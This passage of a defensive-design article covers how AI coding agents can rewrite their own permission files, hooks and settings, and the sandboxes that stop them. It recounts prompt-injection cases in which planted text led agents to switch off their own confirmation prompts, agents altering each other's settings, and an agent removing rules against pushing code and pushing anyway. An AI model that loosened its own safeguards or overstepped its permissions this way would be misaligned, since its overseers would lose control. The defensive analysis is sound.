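# Limiting an AI agent's write access to its own operating environment and browser configuration

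## What an agent's environment is, and why writing to it is a special case

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, such as a shell for running commands, a file editor or a browser. The model only produces text. Ordinary software called the harness runs the tool calls in that text and applies the permission rules. The agent's environment is everything it runs in: files, installed programs, settings, network rules, credentials and browser. On a developer's laptop, most of this belongs to the developer, while a hosted agent works in a virtual machine or container on someone else's servers. The workspace is the folder or repository within the environment where the agent's work belongs.

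Part of the environment determines what the agent may do. If the agent can write to that part, it can change its own permissions.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test. The repository holds the source code, the tests and a file listing the commands that need the developer's approval: those that install packages, upload data or publish code to the shared repository. Every other command runs without approval. The agent has a tool that can edit any file in the repository. The agent reads the test, finds that a date function miscounts leap years, and corrects the function, which is an ordinary edit that needs no special treatment.

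Suppose instead that the test fails because it needs a package that isn't installed. The agent can request approval to install it, or it can open the approvals file, delete the line that requires approval for packages, and install it without a prompt.

### One tool reaches both files

The correction to the date function changes the work product, and if it is wrong, the developer can reject it at the end of the session, having lost only time. Deleting the line from the approvals file changes the rules the agent operates under, and this takes effect before anyone reviews it. By the time the developer sees that the line is missing, the package is on the machine and its installation scripts have run.

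The editing tool makes no such distinction. It takes a path and some new text, and both files are plain text in the same folder. The operating system doesn't block the edit either, because it normally grants rights to accounts rather than to individual tasks. A program that a user starts runs under that user's account, and so do any further programs it starts. This includes the harness, which *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) describes as a process that can open shells, rewrite directory trees and open network connections under the operator's identity.

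An agent inherits the user's permissions because it needs the user's files, compilers and logins to be of much use, and because inheritance saves everyone the work of listing what the agent may access. But the computer then cannot distinguish the agent from the user. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and so the unit of accountability. By default, an agent on a laptop is not a principal of its own, so it can edit any file the user can.

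Hosted agents inherit rights from the machine instead. In *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, Goel (2026) describes an agent as a model, a set of tools, an environment and the privileges available to it. The risk, in Goel's account, comes from privileges that exceed what the task needs and pass through every tool call. Goel distinguishes this from giving an agent too many tools. An agent may have only the tools it needs and still run in a container whose environment variables hold a cloud credential, which any command it runs there can use.

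### The confused deputy

Programs with more rights than the people instructing them caused trouble long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells the nearly true story of a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler kept usage statistics in a file in a system directory, so the operators gave it permission to write there. It also wrote debugging output to any file the customer named. One customer named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked the compiler's permission, which covered the directory, and allowed the write, destroying the billing data.

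According to Hardy, the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the customer and its own licence, and had no way to specify which one it was using for each file. Forbidding it to write debugging output into the system directory might have blocked users with legitimate business there. Forbidding it to write to the billing file by name would have left other sensitive files exposed, and the list would have needed revising with each new one. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy points out that the code was correct when it was written and became wrong when the operators added the licence.

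In the running example, the file-editing tool plays the role of Hardy's compiler. It holds the developer's right to write anywhere in the repository, and it writes to whatever path the agent supplies. The call does not record whether the right being used is one to repair code or one to administer permissions. Hegelich and colleagues apply Hardy's idea one level up, to the whole harness, which takes instructions from both the person who installed the agent and whichever document or tool description the agent last retrieved. This case is arguably worse than Hardy's, because the Tymshare customer had some authority of his own, whereas the author of a web page has only borrowed authority on the user's machine.

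Hardy's remedy is the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and authorizes its use. A compiler that holds one capability for the statistics file, and receives another from the customer for the debugging output, doesn't need permission to write to the directory. Similarly, an editing tool would receive access to the source files but not to the approvals file. Hardy also warns that systems that added capabilities to older mechanisms sometimes suffered more from the combined disadvantages than they gained. Agents mostly run on operating systems that use the older mechanisms, so the usual safeguards only approximate capabilities. The agent keeps the user's account, and the harness or the operating system blocks some of the access that account would otherwise allow.

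### Design principles from 1975

Several of Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles for protection mechanisms apply to those exceptions. Under least privilege, a program or user holds only the rights its task requires. They justify this mainly by the damage that accidents and errors can do, so it applies even to a program nobody suspects of wrongdoing. An agent repairing a test needs the right to read the repository, edit the source and run the tests, but not the right to edit the approvals file.

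Complete mediation requires checking every access to every object. A harness that checks the editing tool's paths but ignores the shell doesn't meet this requirement, because shell commands can write files too. So can the test suite, which may contain code the agent has just written. The principle also requires a system that stores the result of a check to update that result when the authority behind it changes. If a harness approves a script and still applies that approval after the agent rewrites it, the harness is relying on a check of the earlier version.

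Default denial, which Saltzer and Schroeder call fail-safe defaults, means refusing access unless it has been permitted. The approvals file in the example does the opposite. It lists the commands that need approval, so any command left off the list runs freely, and an empty file lets every command run. If it listed the commands that may run without approval, an empty file would make every command need approval. Default denial makes mistakes easier to catch, because users soon complain about a wrongly refused command but may not notice a wrongly permitted one in normal use.

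Replacing a denylist with an allowlist does not stop an agent that can edit the list, because the agent can add a line where before it would have deleted one. Saltzer and Schroeder discuss this problem under the name "dynamics of use", using the example of whether a user called O'Hara could get access to a certain file. The answer depends on O'Hara's current permissions, but also on whether O'Hara can change the permissions on the file, whether O'Hara can change who may change them, and so on. For an agent, the corresponding questions are whether it can install a package, whether it can edit the approvals file, and whether it can edit whatever protects the approvals file. This chain has to end in something the agent cannot change.

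Processor designers met the same regress in hardware. In a simple shared computer, a register holds the range of memory that a program may use. If the program could load any value into that register, the limit would be worthless, so the processor lets only the supervisor program load it. Another bit, which ordinary programs cannot freely set, marks when the supervisor is running.

### Mistake or manipulation

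Prompt injection is one possible reason an agent would delete the line about packages. In prompt injection, the model follows text in a page, file or tool result as if it were an instruction from its user. For example, the failing test might come with a stranger's bug report that includes a sentence telling the agent to relax the approvals.

The other cause is the agent's own behaviour, with no outsider involved. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a threat model in March 2026 that lists overeager behaviour first. An overeager agent understands the goal and is trying to help, but goes further than the user would approve, for instance by using a credential it happened to find. Deleting the line to get the test passing would be another example. Honest mistakes are next on the list, and an agent would make one if it took the approvals file for a leftover from another project.

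Both causes appear in a small experiment by Goel, who gave five tools to an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, now an older model. Goel ran the agent ten times in each of four scenarios, without any defences. In one scenario, the task needed only reading and writing files, but the agent overreached in 40% of runs, usually by using the more powerful shell. In another, which planted instructions in repository files, 90% of runs were unsafe. Ten runs of a scenario designed to bring out a fault are weak evidence of how often it occurs in ordinary work, but they show that an agent can overreach with no attacker present.

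A safeguard that blocked only the manipulated edits would be hard to build, because the write that reaches the disk is the same in all these cases. Only the model's reason for requesting it differs, and the harness would have to infer that reason from the text of the session. Such a safeguard would also be inadequate, since the package installs without approval whatever the reason was. Saltzer and Schroeder remark in a footnote that mechanisms for preventing mistakes have little value as protection if someone can deliberately bypass them. Denying the agent write access to a file, however, protects the file from both overzealous edits and injected instructions. It therefore makes sense to design for the attack and accept that a person must step in when the change is legitimate.

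Detection is still useful. Anthropic's March 2026 design includes a separate probe that screens tool results for prompt injection, and detection can help anyone investigating an incident decide whether to remove a poisoned page or rewrite an instruction. But the protection of the approvals file should not depend on the probe's result.

### The condition on A(t)

The safeguards aim to prevent an agent from giving itself new permissions, whatever its motive. Let A(t) be the set of permitted actions at step t, meaning those the agent can carry out without anyone else's consent. If only the agent has acted between steps t and t+1, then A(t+1) ⊆ A(t) must hold. This also rules out swapping one permission for another, since A(t+1) would then contain an action that was not in A(t).

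In the example, A(0) contains reading and editing any file in the repository and running any command that is not on the approvals list. The agent corrects the date function, and A(1) = A(0). Then it deletes the line about packages, and A(2) = A(1) ∪ {install packages}. The condition fails at that step, before the agent has installed anything.

Suppose instead that the approvals file is a protected path, a file or folder that the harness or sandbox keeps the agent from changing freely, even inside the workspace. Editing that file is no longer in A(0). The agent can still propose the deletion, but the permitted set grows only if the developer accepts it. Saltzer and Schroeder call this separation of privilege and compare it to a lock that takes two keys.

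Some details decide whether the condition really holds:

- Steps have to run on across sessions. If the harness reads the approvals file only when it starts, the deletion changes nothing today and takes effect tomorrow. Goel treats lasting changes to files and configuration as a risk category of their own for this reason.
- A(t) has to count effects, whatever the tool is called. "Run the tests" includes everything the tests do, and if they can write to the approvals file, then so can the agent. Closing that gap is a job for a sandbox: limits on files and network, enforced by the operating system or a virtual machine, that a program inside cannot lift by itself.
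- The set can grow while every permission file stays the same. As *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out, an agent that installs a package gains whatever the package can do, and one that adds a browser extension may gain access to login cookies. The remedy proposed there is to tie the agent's credentials to its current configuration, so that any change voids them and forces a fresh authorization.

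An agent can also get round its own limits by starting a second agent that runs without the restriction on the approvals file. The rule of attenuation forbids this. Under it, authority passed to another process, agent or environment may shrink but never grow. Hegelich and colleagues write the rule as Scope(child) ⊆ Scope(parent), where scope covers permitted tools, file paths, programs and network targets as well as time limits and quotas. This is the same inclusion as in the condition on A(t), but it applies from parent to child instead of from one step to the next.

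The condition does not restrict A(0). An agent that starts with the right to delete a production database can delete it without violating the condition at any step, so the initial permissions must be limited separately by applying least privilege.

The word "alone" also matters because the consent need not come from a person. *When Answering Is Administering* (2026) examines coding agents that let plugins and remote services answer permission prompts, and finds that an answer to one prompt can rewrite the policy that governs every later answer. Even if each individual decision respects the operator's prohibitions, those prohibitions can disappear over a whole run. The paper concludes that a system that keeps no record of who wrote a rule can safely accept only updates that keep every currently denied call denied.

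That is the same as the condition on A(t) if every call is either permitted or denied. Many harnesses can also ask the user, and then the two conditions differ, because an update that changed "ask" to "allow" would enlarge A(t) while leaving every denied call denied. A system that records authorship can be more permissive and let each party remove the restrictions that the record shows it wrote. Of the 2,227 marketplace plugins in the paper's survey, only two sent policy updates.

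## Configuration files that change what an agent may do

Real harnesses keep several files like the approvals file in the running example. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads its settings from four files, according to Anthropic's *Settings files and precedence* as of October 2026. One is in the user's home directory and applies to every project on the machine. Another belongs to the project, and teammates receive it once somebody commits it to the repository. A third holds one user's personal exceptions for that project. An administrator deploys the fourth, a file of managed settings, which takes precedence over the others. Claude Code also writes a separate file for its own use, which stores the login session, the configuration of tool servers and the folders the user has chosen to trust.

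A line in any of these files has an effect only if some program reads it and acts on it. For example, an agent skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads when a task seems to call for it, and the skill's author can list the tools it may use. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that Claude Code applies this list when it authorizes tool calls, while Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building other agents, doesn't read it. What an agent can gain by editing a file therefore depends on which program reads the file, when it does so, and what it does with the contents.

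### Permission and approval rules

The harness reads permission rules to decide whether a tool call may run. Claude Code's rules list which calls to allow, deny, or ask the user about. Anthropic states that Claude Code watches the files that hold these rules and applies most edits, including edits to permissions, without restarting the session. If the approvals file in the example worked this way, the agent could delete the line about packages and install a package with its next command. The change would last until someone restored the line. It would affect everything the file covers, which could be one project, every project on the machine, or every colleague who pulls the next commit and trusts the folder.

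Claude Code combines lists of rules from different configuration files, so an agent needs write access to only one of those files to add a permission. Removing a prohibition is harder, because deny rules apply in every mode and editing one file doesn't remove a deny rule in another.

Users add to these lists in ordinary work. When a user answers a prompt with "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves the answer as an allow rule in the personal file for that project. As long as git doesn't track that file, Claude Code applies its allow rules without first asking whether the user trusts the folder. It does require that step for the file that comes with the repository. Anthropic's reason is that the personal file belongs to the user. That is sensible as long as the file contains only the user's choices, but an allow rule written by an agent would look the same as one the user had approved.

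### Programs that the harness starts

Other settings name a program for the harness to run. Tool servers are separate programs that give an agent extra tools, commonly through the Model Context Protocol standard. Hooks are commands that the harness runs at fixed points, such as the start of a session or the end of a file edit. The harness starts these programs itself, under the user's account, and the model does not decide whether they run.

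An edit to a hook lets an agent do more than a new permission rule would, because permission rules govern the calls that the model makes, and a hook isn't one of them. Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) describe this difference in *Caught in the Hook*, based on their 2025 tests of Claude Code for the security firm Check Point. Claude Code asked for confirmation before running a shell command that the model had requested. But once they had accepted a general prompt to trust the folder, it ran a hook from the project's settings without asking.

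A new hook runs at the next event it applies to, if the harness has loaded the edited file. Tool servers usually start with the session, although some harnesses reload the list after every edit. In both cases, the command runs each time it is triggered until someone removes it. Removing it prevents future runs but doesn't undo what earlier runs did, which may include further edits to the same files.

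### Instructions and memory

Many agents read a file of standing instructions at start-up, often with a name like CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, and some keep notes from one session to the next. The model itself reads these files. Anthropic says that in Claude Code, the harness enforces permission rules, whereas instructions only shape what the model tries to do. On that account, an agent that rewrites its own instructions does not change A(t), the set of permitted actions.

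That is true, but A(t) normally includes many actions that a sensibly instructed agent would never take. The agent in the example is permitted to delete every source file in the repository. New instructions can lead an agent to take an action that was always permitted.

Some harnesses also let a model make the permission decision. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews actions instead of the user. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the classifier's input includes the contents of CLAUDE.md, so both the agent and the classifier read any edit to that file. Whether the edit changes what the classifier allows depends on how it weighs that text against its own rules.

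Li and colleagues classify poisoned instruction and memory files as a form of persistence. A skill that can write to disk can add lines to these files that steer later sessions, even when nobody uses the skill. The model can't tell which entries the user wrote and which the skill inserted, so uninstalling the skill doesn't end its influence. They also describe a related scenario in which the skill edits configuration files, for example to approve dangerous operations in advance. This affects everything the agent does afterwards, even when the skill isn't used.

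Li and colleagues trace both scenarios to choices that the skills standard leaves to each harness, and judge that harness makers can mitigate them without changing the standard. But one approval at installation covers a skill in all later sessions, even after its author has changed the contents, and they think only a revision of the standard would fix that.

### Settings that redirect network traffic

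A harness also typically reads the model provider's address, and that of any proxy, from its settings. Changing either address benefits whoever runs the server at the new one, because the harness's requests carry the user's API key. The change gives the agent no new action, so it falls outside the condition on A(t), which covers only what the agent can do.

Donenfeld and Vanunu found that with one developer's key they could read, add and delete the whole team's files in a shared workspace in Anthropic's API, because uploaded files belong to the workspace, not to an individual key. They could also run up charges. Restoring the old address stops the leak, but a key that has already leaked keeps working until someone revokes it.

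According to Anthropic's documentation for auto mode, as of October 2026, the classifier by default blocks an agent from changing an API address to point to an outside host that doesn't fit the task. The block also covers example files, which no program reads until a developer copies them.

### MITRE's catalogue entry

MITRE, an American non-profit research organization, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. Its entry AML.T0081, *Modify AI Agent Configuration*, covers adversaries who change an agent's configuration files. These changes can include rewriting the system prompt, replacing sources of knowledge and altering the settings of connected tools. They can, for example, send output to a malicious service or disable the controls that keep a person involved in decisions about harmful actions.

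MITRE stresses in its definition that such changes persist after the agent running at the time has stopped. Closing a session that has gone wrong and opening a new one is a natural first response, but it only clears the model's context and doesn't restore the file.

The definition also covers every agent that shares the configuration. If the developer in the running example has a second agent writing documentation in the same repository, that agent also starts with the shortened approvals list. It can then install packages too, even though nobody has misled it and it has edited nothing.

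A separate MITRE entry, *AI Agent Context Poisoning* (AML.T0080), covers instructions that an attacker gets into an agent's memory or conversation. The line between the two entries is roughly the one Anthropic draws between what the harness enforces and what the model reads, except that MITRE counts the system prompt as configuration. Both definitions assume an attacker, so AML.T0081 would not cover an agent that shortened the approvals list on its own initiative, even though the resulting file would be the same.

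### Agents that switched off their own approvals

On 29 June 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported to Microsoft that GitHub Copilot, an agent working inside the code editor VS Code, could disable its own confirmation prompts. Copilot could create and change files in the workspace without approval, including the project's settings file. One experimental setting, present in the ordinary release, turned off every confirmation. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, the account on Rehberger's blog, describes how text planted in a source file led the agent to change that setting. The change took effect at once, and the agent could then run shell commands without asking. At least two other researchers found the same weakness independently, and Microsoft fixed it in August 2025.

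VS Code showed users each edit with buttons to keep or undo it, but these didn't stop an edit from taking effect before the user chose. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections*, which GitHub Security Lab (2025) announced on 25 August, explains that the editing tool had already written the change to disk, so the keep button did nothing, and that VS Code reloaded its settings and list of tool servers after every change. In GitHub's test, text in a bug report led the agent to alter the command that starts a tool server, and the altered command ran before the tester could respond.

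By the time of that post, VS Code no longer let the agent edit files outside the workspace, and a preview version asked for confirmation before any edit to a sensitive file such as a configuration file. As of October 2026, Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* describes a similar approval step. It warns that the step applies to supported edits and isn't guaranteed to stop changes made by commands or other tools, and that automatic approval modes can bypass it.

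### Agents that changed each other's settings

Other makers also began to stop agents from overwriting their own settings without permission, but developers often run two agents on the same code. Rehberger's *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* (Embrace The Red, September 2025) reports that Copilot could still write the settings, tool-server and instruction files that Claude Code reads. Claude Code would load the changes the next time the developer started it, and could then alter Copilot's files in return. Willison (2025), in *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, comments that the second agent reopens the weakness that makers had just closed. Microsoft didn't consider the demonstration severe enough for an immediate fix.

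The single-agent condition on A(t) doesn't rule this out, because Copilot's edit enlarges Claude Code's permitted set and leaves Copilot's own unchanged. The rule of attenuation doesn't apply either, because neither agent started the other. The condition has to hold for every agent i in the environment: if only agents have acted between steps t and t+1, then Aᵢ(t+1) ⊆ Aᵢ(t).

It is hard to protect the settings of every agent that might run on the machine, including any the developer installs later. Rehberger's most practical suggestion is that agents should need the user's approval to write to any file or folder whose name begins with a dot. Many development tools keep their settings in these files and folders, so the rule works without a list of every competitor's file names. It doesn't cover instruction files whose names don't start with a dot, such as AGENTS.md.

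For Claude Code, Anthropic instead lists specific protected paths, including the settings folders of Claude Code, VS Code, and several other tools. A write to one of these paths normally triggers a prompt. In auto mode, it goes to the classifier even if an allow rule matches it. In March 2026, *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents* (Kaplan, 2026) described the route through a second agent as still effective, even as agents got better at protecting themselves.

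### When the repository supplies the configuration

Li and colleagues illustrate configuration attacks with two vulnerabilities in Claude Code. In both, the dangerous settings came with a repository the user had downloaded, and the agent did not write them.

The first, CVE-2025-59536 in the public register of software vulnerabilities, concerned tool servers. A project could define them, and Claude Code was supposed to ask the user before starting any. But the project's settings could also approve its own tool servers in advance. Donenfeld and Vanunu found that the commands ran before the user had time to read the question about trusting the folder. They reported this on 3 September 2025, and on 22 September Anthropic made tool servers wait for the user's approval regardless of the repository's settings. (Li and colleagues describe this CVE as a flaw in hooks. The discoverers' timeline ties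 it to tool servers, and shows a separate advisory for the hooks problem, which Anthropic had dealt with in August by making the warning more explicit.)

In CVE-2026-21852, a project's settings could change the address to which Claude Code sent API requests. Claude Code sent its first requests, with the user's key, before the user had answered whether they trusted the project. Donenfeld and Vanunu reported the vulnerability on 28 October 2025. Anthropic fixed it on 28 December, and Claude Code now sends nothing until the user has agreed.

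A repository's settings help determine A(0), the permissions an agent starts with, while an agent's edit to its own settings expands those permissions later. The two problems need different remedies. Denying the agent write access to its settings would not have prevented either CVE, because the files were in place before the agent started. Asking the user whether to trust the folder does not protect against an edit the agent makes after the user has said yes.

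One safeguard is to restrict what a configuration file can authorize. According to Anthropic, Claude Code has a mode that skips permission prompts, and before version 2.1.257 any settings file could turn it on. Since that version, a project's settings files can't, whoever wrote them. The settings file in the user's home directory still can, so it still needs protection from the agent.

### Changes made without an attacker

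*Claude Code's Helpful Escalation of Privileges* (Bosch, 2026) gives an anecdote in which Claude Code received a request that could mean either "tell me how to change the settings" or "change them". Claude Code removed two rules against pushing code, pushed to two repositories and then offered to restore the rules. It is harder to establish how often agents do such things. Goel's experiment helps little, because the unprompted overreach in it mostly involved using the shell, not editing permissions.

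An agent can also weaken its restrictions by accident. Claude Code's settings files use strict JSON, so one stray comma makes the whole file invalid. Suppose an agent leaves a stray comma while adding a harmless preference to a file that also contains deny rules. Anthropic explains that Claude Code reports the error at the start of the next interactive session and asks the user what to do. In a non-interactive run, it skips the broken file without showing a dialog and continues with the rest of the configuration, so the deny rules in that file no longer apply. A harness designed to fail closed would instead refuse to run when it couldn't apply a protection.

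Users sometimes want an agent to edit these files. For example, Claude Code's error dialog offers the model's help with repairing a broken one. Banning these edits entirely would be too strict, so the question is whether to require the user's consent.

### Whether a well-aligned model needs a lock

One objection is that such a requirement is pointless for a model that reliably does what its user wants, because the model will leave the approvals file alone or ask before changing it, and a lock adds only inconvenience. This objection has some merit, since better models should make unwanted edits rarer, and no lock on the settings prevents an agent from misusing the permissions it already has.

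But the model doesn't make every edit. Test suites and scripts inside skills can also write files directly. Li and colleagues note that the output of a skill's script enters the model's context but its source code never does. A model can't refuse an edit that isn't in its context. The two Claude Code vulnerabilities didn't depend on the model's judgement either.

A well-aligned model can still be wrong about what its user wants, because the request was ambiguous or because someone has deceived it. A GitHub researcher found in 2025 that text in tool results could mislead GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Claude Sonnet 4 seemed the best trained to resist, but the researcher could still trick it reliably. All three models are now old, so this is poor evidence about how often current ones fail.

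The failure rate would have to be extremely low, however, because the effects of a bad edit last. Suppose a model wrongly loosens its permissions in one session out of a thousand. If sessions are independent and nobody checks or resets the file, the chance that it is still intact after n sessions is 0.999ⁿ, or about 37% after a thousand sessions. Every session after the first bad edit runs with the looser rules. If several agents share the file, the least reliable one contributes most to the risk.

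A lock hinders a well-aligned model very little, because it prevents only edits the model would have made without asking, and by assumption a well-aligned model makes hardly any. The main exception is unattended work, where a legitimate change has to wait until somebody returns. In auto mode, Anthropic lets the classifier review such changes. Claude Code leaves tool results out of the requests it sends to the classifier, so that hostile text in a file or web page can't manipulate the classifier directly. The classifier's review replaces the user's consent with a second model's judgement, and Anthropic warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety".

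The objection is more persuasive for memory files. An agent that keeps notes for later sessions has to write them as part of its normal work, and asking the user to approve every note would defeat much of the purpose. Much therefore depends on the model's judgement about what to write down and what to believe when it reads the notes back.

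## Read-only paths and operating-system sandboxes

Both the harness and the operating system can refuse a write to the approvals file. The harness checks the tool call that the model requests, while the operating system checks a running program's attempt to open the file. Only the operating system's check covers every program that might write to it.

### One write, two checks

Suppose the agent in the running example calls its editing tool to delete the line about packages. The harness compares the path in the call with its list of protected paths, finds the approvals file there and asks the developer to approve the edit. If the file weren't on the list and the laptop had no sandbox, the edit would go through, because the harness runs under the developer's account and the operating system lets that account change the file.

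When the agent runs the test suite through the shell tool, the harness can check the text of the command, but that text doesn't mention the approvals file. The harness starts the test runner as a separate process, a running program that makes its own requests to the operating system, and the test runner starts more processes for individual tests. If a test rewrites the approvals file, its request goes straight to the operating system. The rule on the editing tool has no effect because nothing has called that tool.

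NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, published by its AI Red Team in January 2026, says that checks inside the application aren't enough because the application can't observe or control a subprocess once it is running. Attackers often exploit this by using a permitted tool to reach a restricted one.

A harness can narrow the gap by analysing the command's text. As of November 2026, Claude Code splits a compound command into its parts and checks each one. It also checks any file that receives a command's output against the protected paths. This catches writes that are explicit in the command. But Anthropic warns that rules for shell commands match only text, so a rule that forbids a program covers the usual way of invoking it but "isn't a security boundary around the program". Anthropic recommends sandboxing for limits that don't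 depend on the text.

To sandbox a command, the harness has the operating system start it with reduced rights, and every process that the command starts inherits them. When the test tries to open the approvals file for writing, the operating system denies the request, regardless of which program made it or why.

Suppose a sandbox lets processes write to a set of files W, except for a protected subset P. Let C be the set of files that determine what the agent may do. The sandbox prevents the agent from enlarging A(t) by writing to files only if no file in C is writable, that is, if C ∩ (W \ P) = ∅. The operating system enforces W and P reliably, but someone has to work out which files belong in C.

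The harness's check is still useful alongside a sandbox because the operating system can only allow or refuse an edit, whereas the harness can show it to the developer and ask for approval. The sandbox also covers only processes that start inside it, and NVIDIA notes that hooks and tool servers often run outside. Commands can sometimes leave the sandbox too. As of November 2026, Claude Code, for example, can by default retry a sandboxed command outside the sandbox, and an existing permission rule can approve the retry without a prompt. A strict mode turns these retries off.

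### The Codex sandbox

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs on the developer's own machine. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*, from November 2026, describes permission profiles that set the file and network limits for a session. The built-in workspace profile lets commands write anywhere in the repository except in read-only folders such as `.git` and `.codex`. Codex can therefore edit source code without asking each time but can't directly change its own project settings, which are in `.codex`.

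The `.git` folder needs protection because it can hold Git hooks, programs that Git runs at events such as a commit. If an agent could write a hook, the developer's next commit would run it under the developer's account, outside the sandbox. Git also stores commits in this folder, so when it is protected, an agent has to ask for more access to commit its work.

The sandbox restricts reads much less than writes. A sandboxed command can read nearly everything the user can, because compilers and build tools depend on libraries and configuration outside the repository. OpenAI says restricting reads to the workspace would break many ordinary workflows, and accepts that commands may be able to read sensitive files elsewhere on the machine, including ones that contain API keys.

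The profile also disables network access, so a command that reads a key can't upload it directly. If a developer turns on the network for convenience without restricting reads, every command can send out whatever it can read.

The agent in the running example also has no network connection. Even if the approvals file were in an unprotected folder and the agent had shortened it, the install command would fail because it couldn't download the package. The agent would have to ask for network access.

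Codex doesn't contain a single sandbox of its own. It uses whatever each operating system offers:

- On macOS, it uses Seatbelt, a sandboxing framework built into the system. OpenAI's *codex-core*, a technical note from April 2026, explains that the Seatbelt profile allows writes in the workspace but keeps `.git` and `.codex` read-only. Sometimes `.git` is only a small file that points to a folder elsewhere, and the profile then protects that folder too.
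- On Linux, it uses bubblewrap, a program that gives a process its own view of the file system. Bubblewrap first presents the whole disk as read-only, then makes the workspace writable, and finally makes the protected folders inside it read-only again. A separate filter on requests to the operating system blocks the network. As of June 2026, OpenAI told Linux users to install bubblewrap themselves first.
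- On Windows, OpenAI had to build a sandbox out of several parts.

When the engineer David Wiesen joined the Codex team in September 2025, Windows users could either approve nearly every command or let Codex run everything without restrictions. Wiesen recounts in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that none of Windows' own isolation tools fitted. AppContainer, the native Windows sandbox, suits apps whose access needs are known in advance, while a coding agent may start any program. Windows also has integrity levels, which stop less trusted processes from writing to more trusted files. Marking the workspace as low-trust would have let Codex write there, but it would also have let every other low-trust process on the machine do so.

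Wiesen's first prototype used a write-restricted token, a Windows feature that allows a write only if both the user's account and an additional identity, created only for the sandbox, have permission to make it. Codex gave this additional identity write access to the workspace but denied it access to `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents`. A process with a write-restricted token needs both permissions, whereas Hardy's compiler could write wherever either of its two authorities allowed.

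The prototype was much weaker at blocking network access. Without administrator rights, it could only set environment variables that directed common tools to a dead address, and any program that ignored those variables could still connect. Windows Firewall can block a user's traffic, but the sandboxed commands ran under the developer's account, so a rule against them would have blocked the developer's own traffic too.

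Wiesen solved this by creating two extra Windows users, one of which the firewall blocks, and running the agent's commands under one of them. The commands then act as a separate principal, in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense. This takes more work to set up. An administrator must approve the installation, and because Windows users can't normally read each other's profile folders, Codex must also grant the new users read access to the directories that development tools need.

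### Claude Code's protected paths

Claude Code combines an optional sandbox for shell commands with a list of protected paths that the harness checks. What happens to a write to one of these paths depends on the permission mode, which determines what Claude Code may do without asking. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* gave these rules in September 2026:

| Mode | Ordinary edit in the workspace | Write to a protected path |
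|---|---|---|
| Manual | Asks the user | Asks the user |
| Accept edits | Goes ahead | Asks the user |
| Plan | Waits until the user approves a plan | Goes to the classifier if available, otherwise asks the user |
| Auto | Goes ahead | Goes to the classifier |
| Don't ask | Fails unless already approved | Fails |
| Bypass permissions | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |

In plan mode, writes to protected paths go ahead if the user has made bypass mode available in the session, even though the model is still instructed to plan without editing. According to Anthropic, by November this exception applied only in interactive terminal sessions.

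No allow rule in a settings file changes these outcomes, so an agent gains nothing by first adding a rule that lets it edit the settings folder. However, when Claude Code asks the developer to approve a write to that folder, the prompt can offer to allow further edits there for the rest of the session. A developer who accepts this offer for one harmless change also approves later edits that may not be harmless.

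From version 2.1.283, interactive Claude Code sessions in a terminal or in VS Code start in auto mode by default, and a classifier model decides whether the agent may edit its own settings. Users who don't want that can start a session in a restricted mode, in which the classifier can't approve writes to protected paths. Another setting blocks writes outside the working directories and, in every mode, stops Claude Code's file tools from editing any settings file.

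Bypass mode skips nearly all prompts, including those for protected paths. Deny rules still apply, but the agent may now edit the files that contain them. Anthropic says to use this mode only in isolated environments, such as a container or virtual machine without internet access, where Claude Code can't damage the host. On Linux and macOS, Claude Code won't start in this mode with root (administrator) privileges unless it detects that it is already in a sandbox.

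The mode makes sense in such an environment. If A(0) already contains everything the container permits, an agent that rewrites its own settings gains no new permission, and only the container's boundary limits it. On a developer's laptop, the same mode lets the agent change the settings of other tools and the files that run whenever the developer opens a terminal.

### NVIDIA's three mandatory controls

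The NVIDIA team considers three controls mandatory for agents that run commands:

- Block network access except to known destinations. This prevents a hijacked agent from sending out data or giving an attacker a remote connection to the machine.
- Block writes outside the workspace. Files there include the scripts that run when a terminal opens, and programs that the user will later start by name. An agent that could change either could get its own code to run outside the sandbox.
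- Block writes to configuration files, wherever they are.

The last control is necessary because the second leaves the workspace writable, and agents keep many of their configuration files there, including those that define hooks and tool servers. Hooks and tool servers often run outside the sandbox, so an agent confined to its workspace could still escape by editing the files that define them. Restricting writes to a folder can't prevent this, because the danger has little to do with where the file is.

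NVIDIA is stricter here than Anthropic. It says the harness shouldn't even be able to ask the user to approve an agent's edit to a configuration file, and the user should make any such change by hand. One reason to agree is that people who answer many prompts start to approve them without reading. The agent can still help by reading a broken settings file and showing the developer a corrected version to paste in. Making changes by hand is a small inconvenience for most people, who rarely edit these files, but it would be a nuisance for anyone who develops plugins or hooks for a living.

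For everything else, NVIDIA suggests a tiered policy. An organization first lists critical files that no user can unlock. The agent may then read and write freely in its workspace, except for configuration files, and carry out specific operations its work requires. Any other action is denied unless the user approves it, and each approval should apply only once. This policy applies Saltzer and Schroeder's default denial, with an exception for the workspace.

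The Codex workspace profile largely follows the three mandatory controls, but it differs from NVIDIA's advice in two ways. NVIDIA recommends, but doesn't require, blocking agents from reading files outside the workspace. OpenAI rejects this as a default because too much would stop working. NVIDIA's configuration rule also covers the files of any agent or extension, whereas OpenAI's example folders belong to Git and Codex. A developer who runs Codex alongside another agent should check that the other agent's settings are read-only too.

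### Files that another program runs later

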